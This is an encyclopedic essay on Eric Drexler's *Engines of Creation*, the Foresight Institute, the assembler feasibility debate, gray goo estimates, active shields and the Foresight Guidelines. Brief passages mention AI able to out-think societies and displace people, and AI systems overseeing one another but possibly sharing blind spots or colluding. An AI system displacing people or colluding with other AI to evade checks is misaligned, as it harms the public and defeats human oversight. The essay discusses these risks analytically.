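# Drexler and the Foresight Institute on the risks of nanotechnology and its timing relative to AI

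## Assemblers, thinking machines and the founding of the Foresight Institute

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed method of manufacture in which machines the size of large molecules would build products by placing molecules exactly where a design requires. Its advocates also call it molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. The American engineer Eric Drexler explained the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He warned that some of these machines would be able to copy themselves, that thinking machines were also coming, and that a society unprepared for both might not survive them. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year to begin preparing. Forty years later, nobody has built an assembler, the book's central machine, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone can.

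Drexler had already made the technical case in a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which argued that chemists who could design proteins could work their way towards machinery that positions reactive molecules (Ventura, 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40*). Anchor Press/Doubleday later published *Engines of Creation*, with a foreword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Drexler was then a research affiliate at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which helps explain why a book about chemistry has a chapter on thinking machines.

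### What an assembler would do

Drexler's proof of concept was the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that follows instructions to build complicated molecules. It moves along a strand of RNA and adds one amino acid after another to a protein, in the order that the strand specifies.

An assembler would do the same job with a wider range of materials. A tiny computer or a molecular tape supplies each instruction. A conveyor brings up a reactive molecule, and an arm presses it against a chosen spot on the workpiece at a chosen angle. A bond forms, the arm withdraws, and the cycle starts again. The arm is meant to prevent the unwanted reactions that happen in a chemist's flask, where molecules collide at random and many meet in the wrong way.

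A single assembler arm would build very little, and even a sheet of them would be slow. In chapter 4 Drexler imagined a sheet in which each arm places a million atoms per second and covers a patch of 10,000 atoms per layer. The sheet would add a hundred layers per second, so a slab one metre thick would take more than a year. To speed this up, he proposed having small machines make blocks for larger machines to stack, and using huge numbers of assemblers at once. He described a vat in which assemblers smaller than bacteria link up into a scaffold and build a rocket engine out of diamond fibre and sapphire in less than a day.

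A replicator is a machine that can make copies of itself. If it contains about a billion atoms and places a million per second, it needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build a copy. If the copies also copy themselves, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator would have become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, whereas a machine whose copies could not reproduce would have made only 36. The 69 billion replicators would together weigh about a milligram, but if the doubling continued, the population would weigh a ton within a day of the start and more than the Earth within two. Drexler pointed out that the vat would run out of chemicals long before that.

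In the gray goo scenario, a replicator does not run out of chemicals because it lives on the same things as living organisms. It would have to be autonomous, carrying its own instructions and all the machinery it needs, and it would have to find energy and raw material outdoors. In chapter 11 Drexler imagined artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, which could still crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. He used the name "gray goo" to make the point that a replicator could outcompete life and still be worth less than crabgrass, not to describe its colour or texture. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle preferred the term "global ecophagy" in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

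### Two kinds of AI and four dangers

In chapter 5 Drexler divided artificial intelligence into two kinds. Technical AI deals with the physical world by designing and testing things, while social AI deals with human minds through conversation, persuasion and the understanding of motives. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, measures only social AI. Drexler thought that this had misled people about what to watch for, since a system could be very bad at conversation and still be what the chapter calls a powerful engine of design. His example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised new electronic components and won a tournament of a fleet-design war game. Technical AI mattered more to the timetable, because automated engineering would hasten assemblers, which would in turn supply faster computers.

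Chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", sets out four dangers. The first is an accident with replicators, with gray goo as the extreme case. The second is that AI systems able to out-think whole societies might gain enough knowledge and power to displace people, whether or not the result would be an improvement.

The other two do not require a runaway machine. A state with replicating assemblers could produce advanced weapons in great quantity almost at once, turning a small lead in the laboratory into a decisive military advantage before rivals could respond. A state with both assemblers and AI could do without its population. Rulers have always needed people to grow food, make goods, fight and administer, and Drexler thought this need limited how badly even a tyranny could treat them. Assemblers would replace manual workers and AI would replace engineers and officials, so a tyranny could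 discard its subjects instead of having to control them.

The four dangers do not all depend on the same technology. Gray goo requires a free-living replicator, but the military danger requires only a factory that can quickly build more factories, and the danger from AI requires no nanotechnology. Refuting the gray goo scenario therefore leaves most of the chapter's argument intact, which matters for the dispute over feasibility.

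### Foresight as the remedy

Drexler did not think that anyone could stop these technologies. Too many companies and governments were competing, and each step towards an assembler would pay for itself as medicine, materials or computing. Foresight International's review of *Engines of Creation* gives the argument in brief: competition drives technology on, a faster pace makes a fatal error more likely, and since people cannot slow the pace they had better improve their foresight. (Automated defences, which Drexler called active shields, were another part of the plan.)

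In chapter 13 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an institution called the fact forum, which he adapted from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's "science court". Experts on opposite sides of a technical dispute would state their factual claims, answer each other under a referee, and produce a written account of what both sides accept and what remains open. The forum would not consider policy questions. Chapter 14 adds hypertext, a form of linked electronic publishing that Ted Nelson had advocated since the 1960s. Drexler wanted links that work in both directions, so that anyone reading a claim could also find its published rebuttals. The World Wide Web, which arrived a few years later, has only one-way links.

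The Foresight Institute grew directly out of this. According to an encyclopedia entry on *The Engines of Creation*, Drexler persuaded the publisher to print the institute's post office box in the book before the institute existed. Its stated aim was to help "prepare society for anticipated advanced technologies", which is much broader than promoting nanotechnology. It began by bringing people together. The writer Stewart Brand had noticed that researchers in several disciplines were working toward the same goal without knowing about one another, and he urged Drexler and Peterson to assemble them. The first Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology met at Stanford University in 1989. Two years later the founders published a second popular book, *Unbounding the Future* (1991), with Gayle Pergamit. Today the Foresight Institute describes itself as a research organisation that works through grants,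 events, prizes and fellowships.

### Whether an assembler is possible

The best-known critic, Richard Smalley, was a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes. He was also an admirer, who read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later credited it with leading him into nanotechnology. He gave the keynote at Foresight's 1997 conference and explained his objections to assemblers in an interview there with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

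Smalley objected that an assembler's mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky. When a new atom joins a structure, some 10 to 20 atoms around it also shift, each in three directions, so the assembler would have to control up to 60 separate motions. A finger for every atom would not fit into a space about a nanometre across, and an atom that bonded to a finger would not come off in the right place. In his 2001 *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley asked how soon such robots would appear and replied that "the simple answer is never".

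In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between the two men, introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that no assembler design has such fingers. The machine, he said, moves a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms are already held in place by their own bonds, and enzymes and ribosomes don't need fingers either. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his proposal contained no enzymes. It was a desktop factory with conveyors and computers, and if a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose other conditions or another target. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that the reactions that work reliably this way might make "a very, very short list", and accused Drexler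 of having frightened children.

Drexler has the stronger argument on fat fingers. Smalley's objection is sound against a machine that nobody had proposed, and he had told Pescovitz in 1997 that a finger with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip could probably do the job. His argument about water was also weak, since Alexander Klibanov's group at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes still work in nearly dry organic solvents. Drexler's case is weaker on the short list, because only experiments can show how many reactions a positioning machine could carry out reliably, and he had only calculations.

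Smalley and Drexler were also partly arguing about different machines. Smalley was attacking the self-copying robots of 1986, while Drexler was defending the design in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, which he insisted involved "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Readers who remembered the vat and the rocket engine might understandably have confused the two. The change in design makes gray goo seem less likely, but it does little to reduce the military danger, because *Nanosystems* also proposed production systems able to double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, less than three hours.

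Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, was a more patient critic. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on the blog Soft Machines, he wrote that *Nanosystems* has no obvious errors and breaks no physical law, and that living cells prove that some form of advanced nanotechnology is possible. He doubted the engineering, because Drexler had scaled down the gears and bearings of ordinary machinery to a size at which surfaces cling strongly and heat keeps everything in motion. Many components also remained "black boxes", and no one had a convincing route from soft, protein-like machines to stiff, diamond-like ones. In another post, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones noted that many micro-electromechanical devices already fail through friction and sticking as engineers shrink them. Drexler's supporters expect to prevent this with perfectly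 smooth surfaces and the exclusion of every stray molecule. Jones called that an article of faith and asked for simulations of complete mechanisms at realistic temperatures.

Drexler had asked in both of his 2003 letters for an independent scientific review, more or less a fact forum. The official assessments that followed were less thorough than that, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, examined them in 2015. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had found nothing in refereed journals to suggest that such machines were possible. But its report gave the subject two pages, cited very little, and seemed to address the older, free-roaming assemblers.

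The US National Research Council examined the question more closely in a 2006 review requested by Congress, though it gave it only four pages. Its committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but declined to rely on them because it concluded that no one could yet predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies that such systems would reach. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to laboratory work. That seems the right verdict on the evidence of the time, since finding no mistakes in a calculation doesn't show that the machine can be built.

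Open Philanthropy's short inquiry, based mainly on conversations with five specialists including Drexler and Jones, found no scientific consensus on whether the technology is feasible even in principle. Most of the five thought some version of it plausible. Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, said that a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on the route. The others expected it later. The decade has passed without such a version appearing, but the forecast was conditional, and in 2015 the US government's nanotechnology programme of more than $1.5 billion a year included no focused effort to develop one.

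### What laboratories have built by late 2026

Chemists and physicists have made several of the pieces. In 1990, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms to spell "IBM". Paul Rothemund's *Folding DNA to create nanoscale shapes and patterns* (2006) showed how to fold a long DNA strand into almost any flat shape about 100 nanometres across.

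Protein design has gone much as Drexler hoped. In 1986 he argued that designing a protein to fold predictably is easier than predicting how a natural one folds, and design did come first. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington produced a protein with a fold unknown in nature. Reliable prediction came only in 2020, with DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

The closest things to an assembler are two molecular machines from David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester. *Sequence-specific peptide synthesis by an artificial small-molecule machine* (Lewandowski et al., 2013) describes a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular thread, picks off three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. *Stereodivergent synthesis with a programmable molecular machine* (Kassem et al., 2017) describes a molecular arm that swings a molecule between two reactive sites to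 make any one of four products. Both machines control reactions by position, but the first can make only the sequence already strung on its thread, and the chemists ran the second by adding reagents to the flask at each step.

Ventura separates four things that popular accounts treat as one: a molecular machine, an assembler, a manufacturing system and a self-replicating system. Laboratories have many molecular machines and rudimentary assemblers, but a molecular manufacturing system remains a long-term goal. *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts* (2017), by He and colleagues at New York University, reports small DNA structures that doubled in number cycle after cycle. The experimenters supplied every part ready-made and drove each cycle with heat and ultraviolet light, so these structures are a long way from the autonomous replicator of chapter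 11, which would have to feed itself.

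## How to prepare for the first assemblers

In chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler set out a plan for the period around the first working assembler. "Leading force" was his term for whichever organisation or alliance builds one first. In 1986 he expected this to be the Western democracies acting together, with the Soviet Union some way behind. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead, contain their own machines, and use that time to build automated defences. He arrived at this plan largely by ruling out the alternatives.

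### The strategies Drexler rejected

Personal restraint fails because other people will carry on the work. A local ban is worse, because a popular movement can stop research only in countries where the public holds power. If it fully succeeded, it would leave the lead to a more repressive state. Drexler thought that people could at least argue for unilateral nuclear disarmament, since nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy or govern it. Replicators and AI could be used to occupy and govern a country, and a population that had given them up would have no way to resist.

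Drexler thought a worldwide ban with inspections was more promising, but still almost impossible. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as computing leads to AI, so governments would have no natural place to agree to stop. Inspectors can look for the particular isotopes of rare metals that nuclear weapons need, but they could not expect to find a microscopic replicator or a piece of software. Suppression by force would require one power to conquer and occupy rivals that have nuclear weapons. The conqueror would then have to give up the technology itself and watch the whole world forever. If it missed something, the threat would emerge when nobody had worked on defences.

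An all-out unilateral race would involve too many people for too long to stay secret, and Soviet leaders who learned of it might attack while they still could. The balance of power had kept a sort of peace for four decades because a country could fall several years behind in technology and still defend itself. Drexler wrote that with fast replicators or advanced AI, a lag of a single day could be fatal.

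Drexler took the idea of joint development with the Soviet Union seriously. He reasoned that inspectors enforcing an arms treaty would need constant access to each other's laboratories anyway, and that engineers share a language of mathematics and diagrams that diplomats lack. But even if joint development left the two sides evenly matched, whichever struck first would still win.

The plan keeps parts of the rejected strategies. Activists can press for selective delay, which means holding back particular dangerous capabilities until a defence is ready. Cooperation can reassure opponents, so the democracies would offer the Soviet Union a role in building the defences. Soviet leaders would learn something about Western intentions from the offer even if they refused it.

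Drexler's case against local bans is strong if another developer is close behind. His broader claim that nobody can stop these technologies looks weaker now, because companies and governments have spent forty years funding protein design and better microscopes without going on to build an assembler. He seems to have overestimated the pressure to build one, and so underestimated how much selective delay might achieve.

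### How the leading force would buy time

A leading force with a working replicator would first have to keep it from escaping, which Drexler considered the easy part. It could keep the machines behind several walls or in a laboratory in space. It could also design them to be harmless if they escaped. A built-in counter would stop them after a fixed number of copies, and they would depend on artificial "vitamins", chemicals not found in nature. Bacteria can survive and adapt in the wild because they evolved there, but an engineer can leave those abilities out of a replicator. Spare copies of the instructions would let each machine correct its errors before mutations built up.

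Theft is harder to prevent, because thieves are intelligent. Drexler proposed giving people most of what they would want to steal. Limited assemblers would make only the products already in their programs and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. People could have as many goods as they liked, but no machine in public hands would be programmed to make weapons or dangerous replicators.

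Drexler imagined a sealed assembler laboratory for researchers, who would want to do more than run finished programs. It is about the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. The user directs the assemblers inside it and watches the results on a screen. Information can leave the laboratory but matter can't, so the user can safely build and study even a dangerous replicator. If anyone tries to break in, the laboratory destroys its contents. The leading force would also destroy its detailed records of how it made its first unrestricted assemblers, so that nobody could steal those records.

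These measures protect much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. Someone will try to get around the limits on a limited assembler, and one success may be enough if the method spreads. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle compare this to computer viruses. An Austrian programmer had put a program online that asked users a few questions and then generated a malicious virus for them, so they needed hardly any skill. Drexler expected rival groups to develop unrestricted assemblers eventually anyway, and he treated these measures as a way to gain time.

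### Active shields

For permanent protection, Drexler proposed the active shield, an automated defence that detects and stops dangerous replicators or weapons but that nobody can use to attack. Against replicators, he imagined machines working somewhat like white blood cells. His clearest example of a defence that cannot attack was a system in orbit that fires only at a mass launch of missiles and cannot tell whose missiles they are. It would protect both sides, and no general could use it to blockade space.

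A shield against replicators has to cope with designs that nobody has thought of yet. Drexler proposed discovering them through contests in sealed laboratories. One side would design replicators to defeat the shield, the other would improve the shield, and the survivors would go into the next round. The leading force would run both sides of this arms race until it knew the minimum a shield needs to win reliably. Drexler hoped that automated engineering would fit a million years of this work into one year.

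Drexler argued from existing defences, above all the immune system, that a shield could win. A defender fights on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge and the resources of a whole body, and Drexler thought these advantages depended little on the details of any technology. But he admitted in chapter 11 that dangerous replicators will be far simpler to design than a system that can stop them all, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system.

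Both claims can be true, but only if the defender gets a long head start. Immune systems have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and they still fail regularly. Species survive because some individuals resist an infection that kills others. There is only one biosphere, so a shield that failed as often as an immune system would not be good enough.

Drexler's partial answer was that the leading force would use its early military advantage to stop any opponent from catching up. The shield would then face only attacks that people could prepare in secret on protected territory. This makes the shield much easier to engineer, but it also means that the shield works best after one power has already secured its lead.

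### The bridge and its cables

A shield for the whole world would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Drexler thought engineers could achieve this through redundancy, and he gave the example of a suspension bridge that needs five cables to hold it up. Each cable breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. A bridge with only five cables would fall at the first break, after about ten weeks on average.

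A sixth cable helps a great deal, because the bridge now falls only if a second cable breaks while workers are replacing the first. About six cables break each year, and after each break the chance that one of the remaining five will break within the day is about 5/365. The rate of collapse is therefore 6 × 5/365, or 0.082 a year, and the bridge lasts roughly 12 years.

With ten cables, the bridge falls only if six are out at once. For any given break, there are 126 ways to choose five more cables from the other nine, and each of those has a 1/365 chance of breaking within the same day. The rate is 10 × 126/365⁵ a year, which gives the bridge an expected life of about five billion years. (The web edition of the book flags an error in Drexler's arithmetic, but the principle is right.)

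The calculation assumes that the cables break independently. If some shared fault, such as an earthquake or a bad batch of steel, breaks all of them about once a century, the ten-cable bridge lasts about 100 years, because failure rates add. A bridge with a thousand cables would last no longer.

Real systems have such faults. John Downer begins a paper on redundancy in aviation with a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost power from all four engines above the Indian Ocean on 24 June 1982, after flying into volcanic ash. Having four engines protects an aircraft well against a worn part in one of them, but very little against something in the air that all four take in.

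Drexler wrote that engineers who want reliable transport between two islands should build a second bridge to a different design, along with a tunnel, a ferry and airports, rather than only adding cables to one bridge. He also hoped that AI systems could control other AI systems, as institutions control one another, so that people would not have to trust any single system.

The bridge shows how much depends on the differences between those systems. If ten of them make mistakes independently, an error is extremely unlikely to get past all ten. If they share a blind spot or can collude, the last nine add very little. Even designing them separately doesn't guarantee independence. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they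 would have with independent faults.

### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

How much warning a shield would have depends on how quickly replicators spread and how easy they are to detect. Freitas (2000) made a first attempt at estimating this in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. The smallest machine that he thought could live off the biosphere contains about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. All living things weigh some 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. At full speed, a single machine could multiply to that mass in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need weeks to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to about 40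 minutes.

Heat imposes a much tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules, Drexler's estimate for machines whose designers have not tried hard to save energy. Replicators that consumed the second half of the biosphere in one quick doubling would boil or burn the biomass they were consuming. To keep global warming to about 4°C, which Freitas put near the threshold for immediate detection, they would have to spread the process over about 20 months. Faster replicators would release heat more quickly and be detected sooner, while slower ones would take many years, during which ground surveys could find them.

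This reassurance depends on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler also estimated that nearly reversible chemistry might release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would shorten the final doubling in Freitas's calculation from 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas had good reason to doubt that early machines would be so efficient, because even after aeons of evolution, living things use about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon. But that is a judgement about engineering, and later engineers might build more efficient machines.

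Heat monitoring is also poorly suited to detecting some attacks. Freitas considered airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide until they block out the sun. Replicators of the most dangerous size would take almost two days to block one per cent of the light, at which point existing instruments would detect them, and then only 3.5 hours to block nearly all of it. Sensitive dust counters might give a much earlier warning. The replicators would also stop growing exponentially once they shaded one another, so Freitas thought that defenders could still catch up. He proposed releasing 88 kilograms of tiny machines from each of a million sites, to carry a fine net down through the whole atmosphere in about a day. Because these machines would not replicate, defenders would have to build and position them in advance, but they could not multiply out of control.

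An intelligent attacker would let the replicators multiply quietly, then switch them all to killing. Freitas calculated that about five trillion of them, each a micron in radius, could fatally damage a human body in one second, while a milligram of them would need about 60 years. Defenders therefore have to find the replicators early. Checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring machines, with a combined volume of about 1,000 cubic metres.

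Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves, except as software simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and a long research programme on defences. He thought such replicators were highly unlikely to arise by accident, since designing them would take a long and deliberate effort.

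A few weeks later, Finney (2000) posted *Freitas on Gray Goo* to a mailing list, thanking Freitas for bringing numbers to a vague debate but raising several concerns. Another subscriber replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* that even if every detail of the paper were right, it would not show that a safe path to nanotechnology existed. The subscriber argued that nations would first use the technology to build better fighter aircraft and then vast numbers of nuclear weapons, and that people would have to survive that before they needed to worry about the biosphere.

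### Arms races and first strikes

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had already made the military argument at length in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight conference. He used two ideas from Cold War strategy: an arms race is unstable if getting ahead brings a large advantage, and a crisis is unstable if striking first brings one. He thought assemblers would make both unstable, even between countries with equal technology.

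Doubling makes the arms race unstable. If a country's replicating factories can copy themselves in 15 minutes, a rival that starts 15 minutes later has half as much equipment, and one that starts an hour later has a sixteenth as much. No government could safely wait to see whether the other side had begun. Gubrud thought a build-up might use up the available material and energy within a day.

The crisis becomes unstable because the opposing forces would then be mixed together in the oceans and in orbit, each with huge numbers of small weapons close to the other's. An attacker who struck everywhere at once could destroy much of the opposing force before a warning signal could cross it, and this advantage would grow as the weapons multiplied and the distances between them shrank.

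Drexler would have agreed with much of this, which is why he rejected a balance of power. But his plan required a leading force with an overwhelming lead, and Gubrud doubted that any country would have one. Research on the components was under way all over the world, and he expected the cost of an assembler to fall steeply, so that even a very expensive crash programme would gain at most a few years. Nuclear weapons would still deter attack during those years, and an elected government would probably not start a war against a large country that had done nothing to provoke it.

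Stopping nanotechnology would not remove the danger either, because a fully automated economy run by AI could also reproduce its own factories, though more slowly. Gubrud's remedy was arms control, beginning with a ban on weapons in space and leading eventually to a single international security system. He answered Drexler's point about verification by arguing that inspectors could see whether a country was building an enormous arsenal, or the facilities to produce one, even if they might never find a hidden replicator. The weakness in this answer is that, by his own estimate, a build-up takes a day, which leaves inspectors very little time to respond. Gubrud also conceded that a weak agreement would probably collapse in a serious crisis.

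### Who controls the shield

A shield strong enough to stop every replicator on Earth might do terrible damage if it malfunctioned or if someone captured it. The computer scientist Bill Joy called the idea "outlandishly dangerous", and the novelist John Robert Marlow found it "seemingly suicidal". Marlow's *The Superswarm Option* (2004) proposes filling the air, oceans and ground with a swarm of simple defensive machines that have no central command, so that any part could attack another that went wrong. Marlow acknowledged that if the whole swarm went wrong, the disaster would begin everywhere at once and nothing could stop it.

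In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle reply to Joy that blocking research would mainly hold back responsible groups, leaving the world with offensive systems and no defence. They prefer a narrow ban on the most dangerous machines and monitoring of the rest. This is a fair argument for some defence, but it does not show that a global shield would be safe. Freitas's non-replicating defenders are a better answer because a faulty one cannot copy itself, although an enemy could still misuse those already in place.

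The political problem is harder. Drexler acknowledged that his plan would create a concentration of power greater than any in history. He noted that democratic governments can already destroy continents and imprison their citizens, and that people live with this because elections, courts and a free press keep those governments fairly tame. For the shields, he suggested letting other countries inspect the designs and production, so they could check what the shield would do without learning how to build everything in it. But elections, courts and a free press restrain governments that also have rivals and depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. By Drexler's own account in chapter 11, assemblers and AI would end that dependence, and his plan would leave the leading force without rivals.

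People at Foresight later moved away from the idea of a single leading force. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann looked for decentralised ways to reduce the dangers. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of Foresight's online book *Gaming the Future*, describes a "multipolar" active shield. Many parties would run parts of it and watch one another, and if one part began to attack, the rest would combine to stop it. The sensors would encrypt their recordings and reveal them only when they detected something the parties had agreed to forbid, much as a sniffer dog reacts only to explosives in a bag.

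This removes the single owner, but the bridge calculation still applies, because all the parties would adopt the same openly published rules and a flaw in those rules would affect every part of the shield. The chapter also acknowledges a "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. It proposes that all the powers switch on their parts at the same moment, because a country that expected a rival to switch on first would have a reason to attack beforehand. The chapter says it has no simple answer to this.

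## How to write safety rules for developers

An active shield would consist of advanced nanomachines, so nobody could start building one in the 1990s. Writing safety rules for the people who might one day build assemblers was more practical. On 19–21 February 1999, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation also based in Palo Alto, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft some. The workshop produced the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code that was still being revised seven years later.

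### From Monterey to the first public version

The participants included Drexler, Peterson, Ralph Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and later wrote most of the revisions. They took their model from biology. In 1975 biologists had met at Asilomar to agree on precautions for splicing genes between species, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year. The Foresight Institute cited these as evidence that people can prepare for a technology in advance. Privately funded laboratories had kept submitting their experiments for review, although they did not have to.

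The precedent is weaker than it looks. NIH paid for much of the research and could withhold grants from institutions that broke its rules, but Foresight gave no grants. The biologists also had real experiments to review, so a committee could read a proposal and ask for stronger containment. In 1999 there were no assembler experiments for a committee to review.

The group spent 1999 revising its draft, and its members were still debating whether to publish it widely when *Wired* printed Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which called for an end to the most dangerous research. Foresight invited Joy to a workshop on the draft in May 2000. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7, which Foresight published on 14 June 2000, proposes lower premiums for developers who certify that they follow the rules.

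Insurance could encourage developers to guard against ordinary accidents, but it would not help with the worst case. A footnote in Joy's essay cites David Forrest's argument that no developer could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere. No insurer could either, so premiums would not reflect the cost of the accident that worried people most.

### What each rule is meant to prevent

The central technical rule in version 3.7 is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Several other rules are meant to ensure this. One uses Drexler's idea of artificial "vitamins", without which an escaped replicator starves. Another requires a termination date, in case a replicator escapes with a supply of the vitamin or its owner forgets about it. Designers should also route control signals through the whole device, so that a piece that breaks off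 cannot work by itself.

Under the broadcast rule, a machine stores no instructions and receives each one from an outside computer. The operators can stop every machine at once by switching off the transmitter, and someone who steals a machine does not get the design.

The Foresight Guidelines call for any replicator that carries its own blueprint to store it in encrypted form, to prevent the machine from evolving. When a bacterium makes one mistake in copying its DNA, the result is often a slightly different bacterium, and occasionally a fitter one. An encrypted replicator would have to decode its blueprint before using it, and with a suitable cipher, a single wrong character in the stored version would turn the decoded version into nonsense. A mutant would therefore have no workable instructions, and natural selection would have nothing to act on. Encryption does little to stop a skilled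 thief, because a machine that decodes its own blueprint has to carry the key.

An audit trail records who made which copies, so investigators can trace a replicator to its maker, though the record does not stop the replicator from spreading. Tracing matters because the Guidelines also call for legal liability and, where appropriate, prosecution.

The physicist Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting of these ideas and wondered whether cells had evolved something like it to defend against viruses. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Merkle also quote him calling the rules "a bit too cautious", though he added that people could relax them later.

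Two imagined machines illustrate how far the rules apply. The first is a factory tool, a tiny robotic arm fixed to a surface. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a scheme in which such arms build more arms on two facing surfaces, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and a constant stream of control signals, so an arm that came loose would stop working. The arm carries no blueprint to encrypt, but the factory should encrypt its control signals so that nobody can copy or hijack them. The factory's computer can keep the audit trail. The designer can therefore follow every rule with little extra work.

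The second machine is an autonomous replicator that feeds on plants. It breaks the central rule, and the other safeguards do not make up for that. An encrypted blueprint would keep it from evolving, but not from eating plants and copying itself exactly. A termination date might come too late if the machine multiplied as fast as the smallest one in Freitas's calculations. An audit trail would identify the culprit but not stop the machine. To comply, the designer would have to make the machine depend on something it could not find outdoors. That would remove the threat to the biosphere, so anyone who wanted to create such a threat would leave the safeguards out.

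### Factories without free-living replicators

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2004, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A general-purpose assembler that copies itself has to fit the functions of a whole factory into one tiny device, which makes it complicated and inefficient. It would be simpler to fix specialised tools in place, have each do one job, and let larger tools join the blocks that smaller ones make, a scheme that Merkle had called convergent assembly. The Foresight Institute wrote that a machine taken out of such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

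The word "exponential" in the title matters because such factories, like those in *Nanosystems*, could still double their own capacity. Phoenix and Drexler recognised that this left the military danger in place. They wrote that a runaway replicator would be very difficult to build and that there would be little reason to build one, while weapons would be easier to build and would attract more money. They therefore saw arms control as the more serious problem.

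In version 4 of the Guidelines, released in October 2004, Jacobstein added a rule based on the paper. Version 3.7 had included instructions for developers on making replicators safe, but in version 4 the first priority was to avoid using them. Version 4 also covered the risks of inhaling nanoparticles, which companies were already making. Reynolds contributed an analysis by his law students, who thought existing arms-control treaties might not cover weapons based on molecular nanotechnology.

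Jacobstein also turned the rules into three scorecards, on which professionals, companies and governments would rate their own compliance with each item from 0 to 5. The maximum score was 40 for professionals and for companies, and 55 for governments. A scorecard can make a company think about questions it would otherwise ignore, but these were easy to score well on. A maker of nanoparticles for sunscreen could give itself full marks for avoiding self-replicating machines without changing anything it did.

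The fifth version of the Foresight guidelines came out in 2005. In the draft of version 6, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) distinguished existing nanoscale materials from future molecular factories and from replicators. He wrote that the main risk of the factories lies in what people make with them. He thought non-autonomous replicators might be acceptable under tight controls, for example in medicine or environmental monitoring, but warned that a determined group of terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, engineer them into autonomous ones.

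The claims for self-regulation also grew stronger. Version 4 states that professional norms "may be, in some instances" as effective as law at preventing unsafe practices, while version 6 states that they are at least as effective. It is hard to see what happened in the eighteen months between the two versions to justify the change.

### Joy's call to stop and the 99.99 per cent reply

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and he had spoken at the first Foresight conference in 1989. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. In 1999 another physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, so he reread *Engines of Creation*, and some of its safeguards struck him as naive. He thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible would quite likely come within 20 years, but it did not.

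Joy's argument did not depend on that date. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, so for a long time only states could build them. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need only knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves. A small group might then do as much damage as a state. He thought that shields would arrive too late and be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

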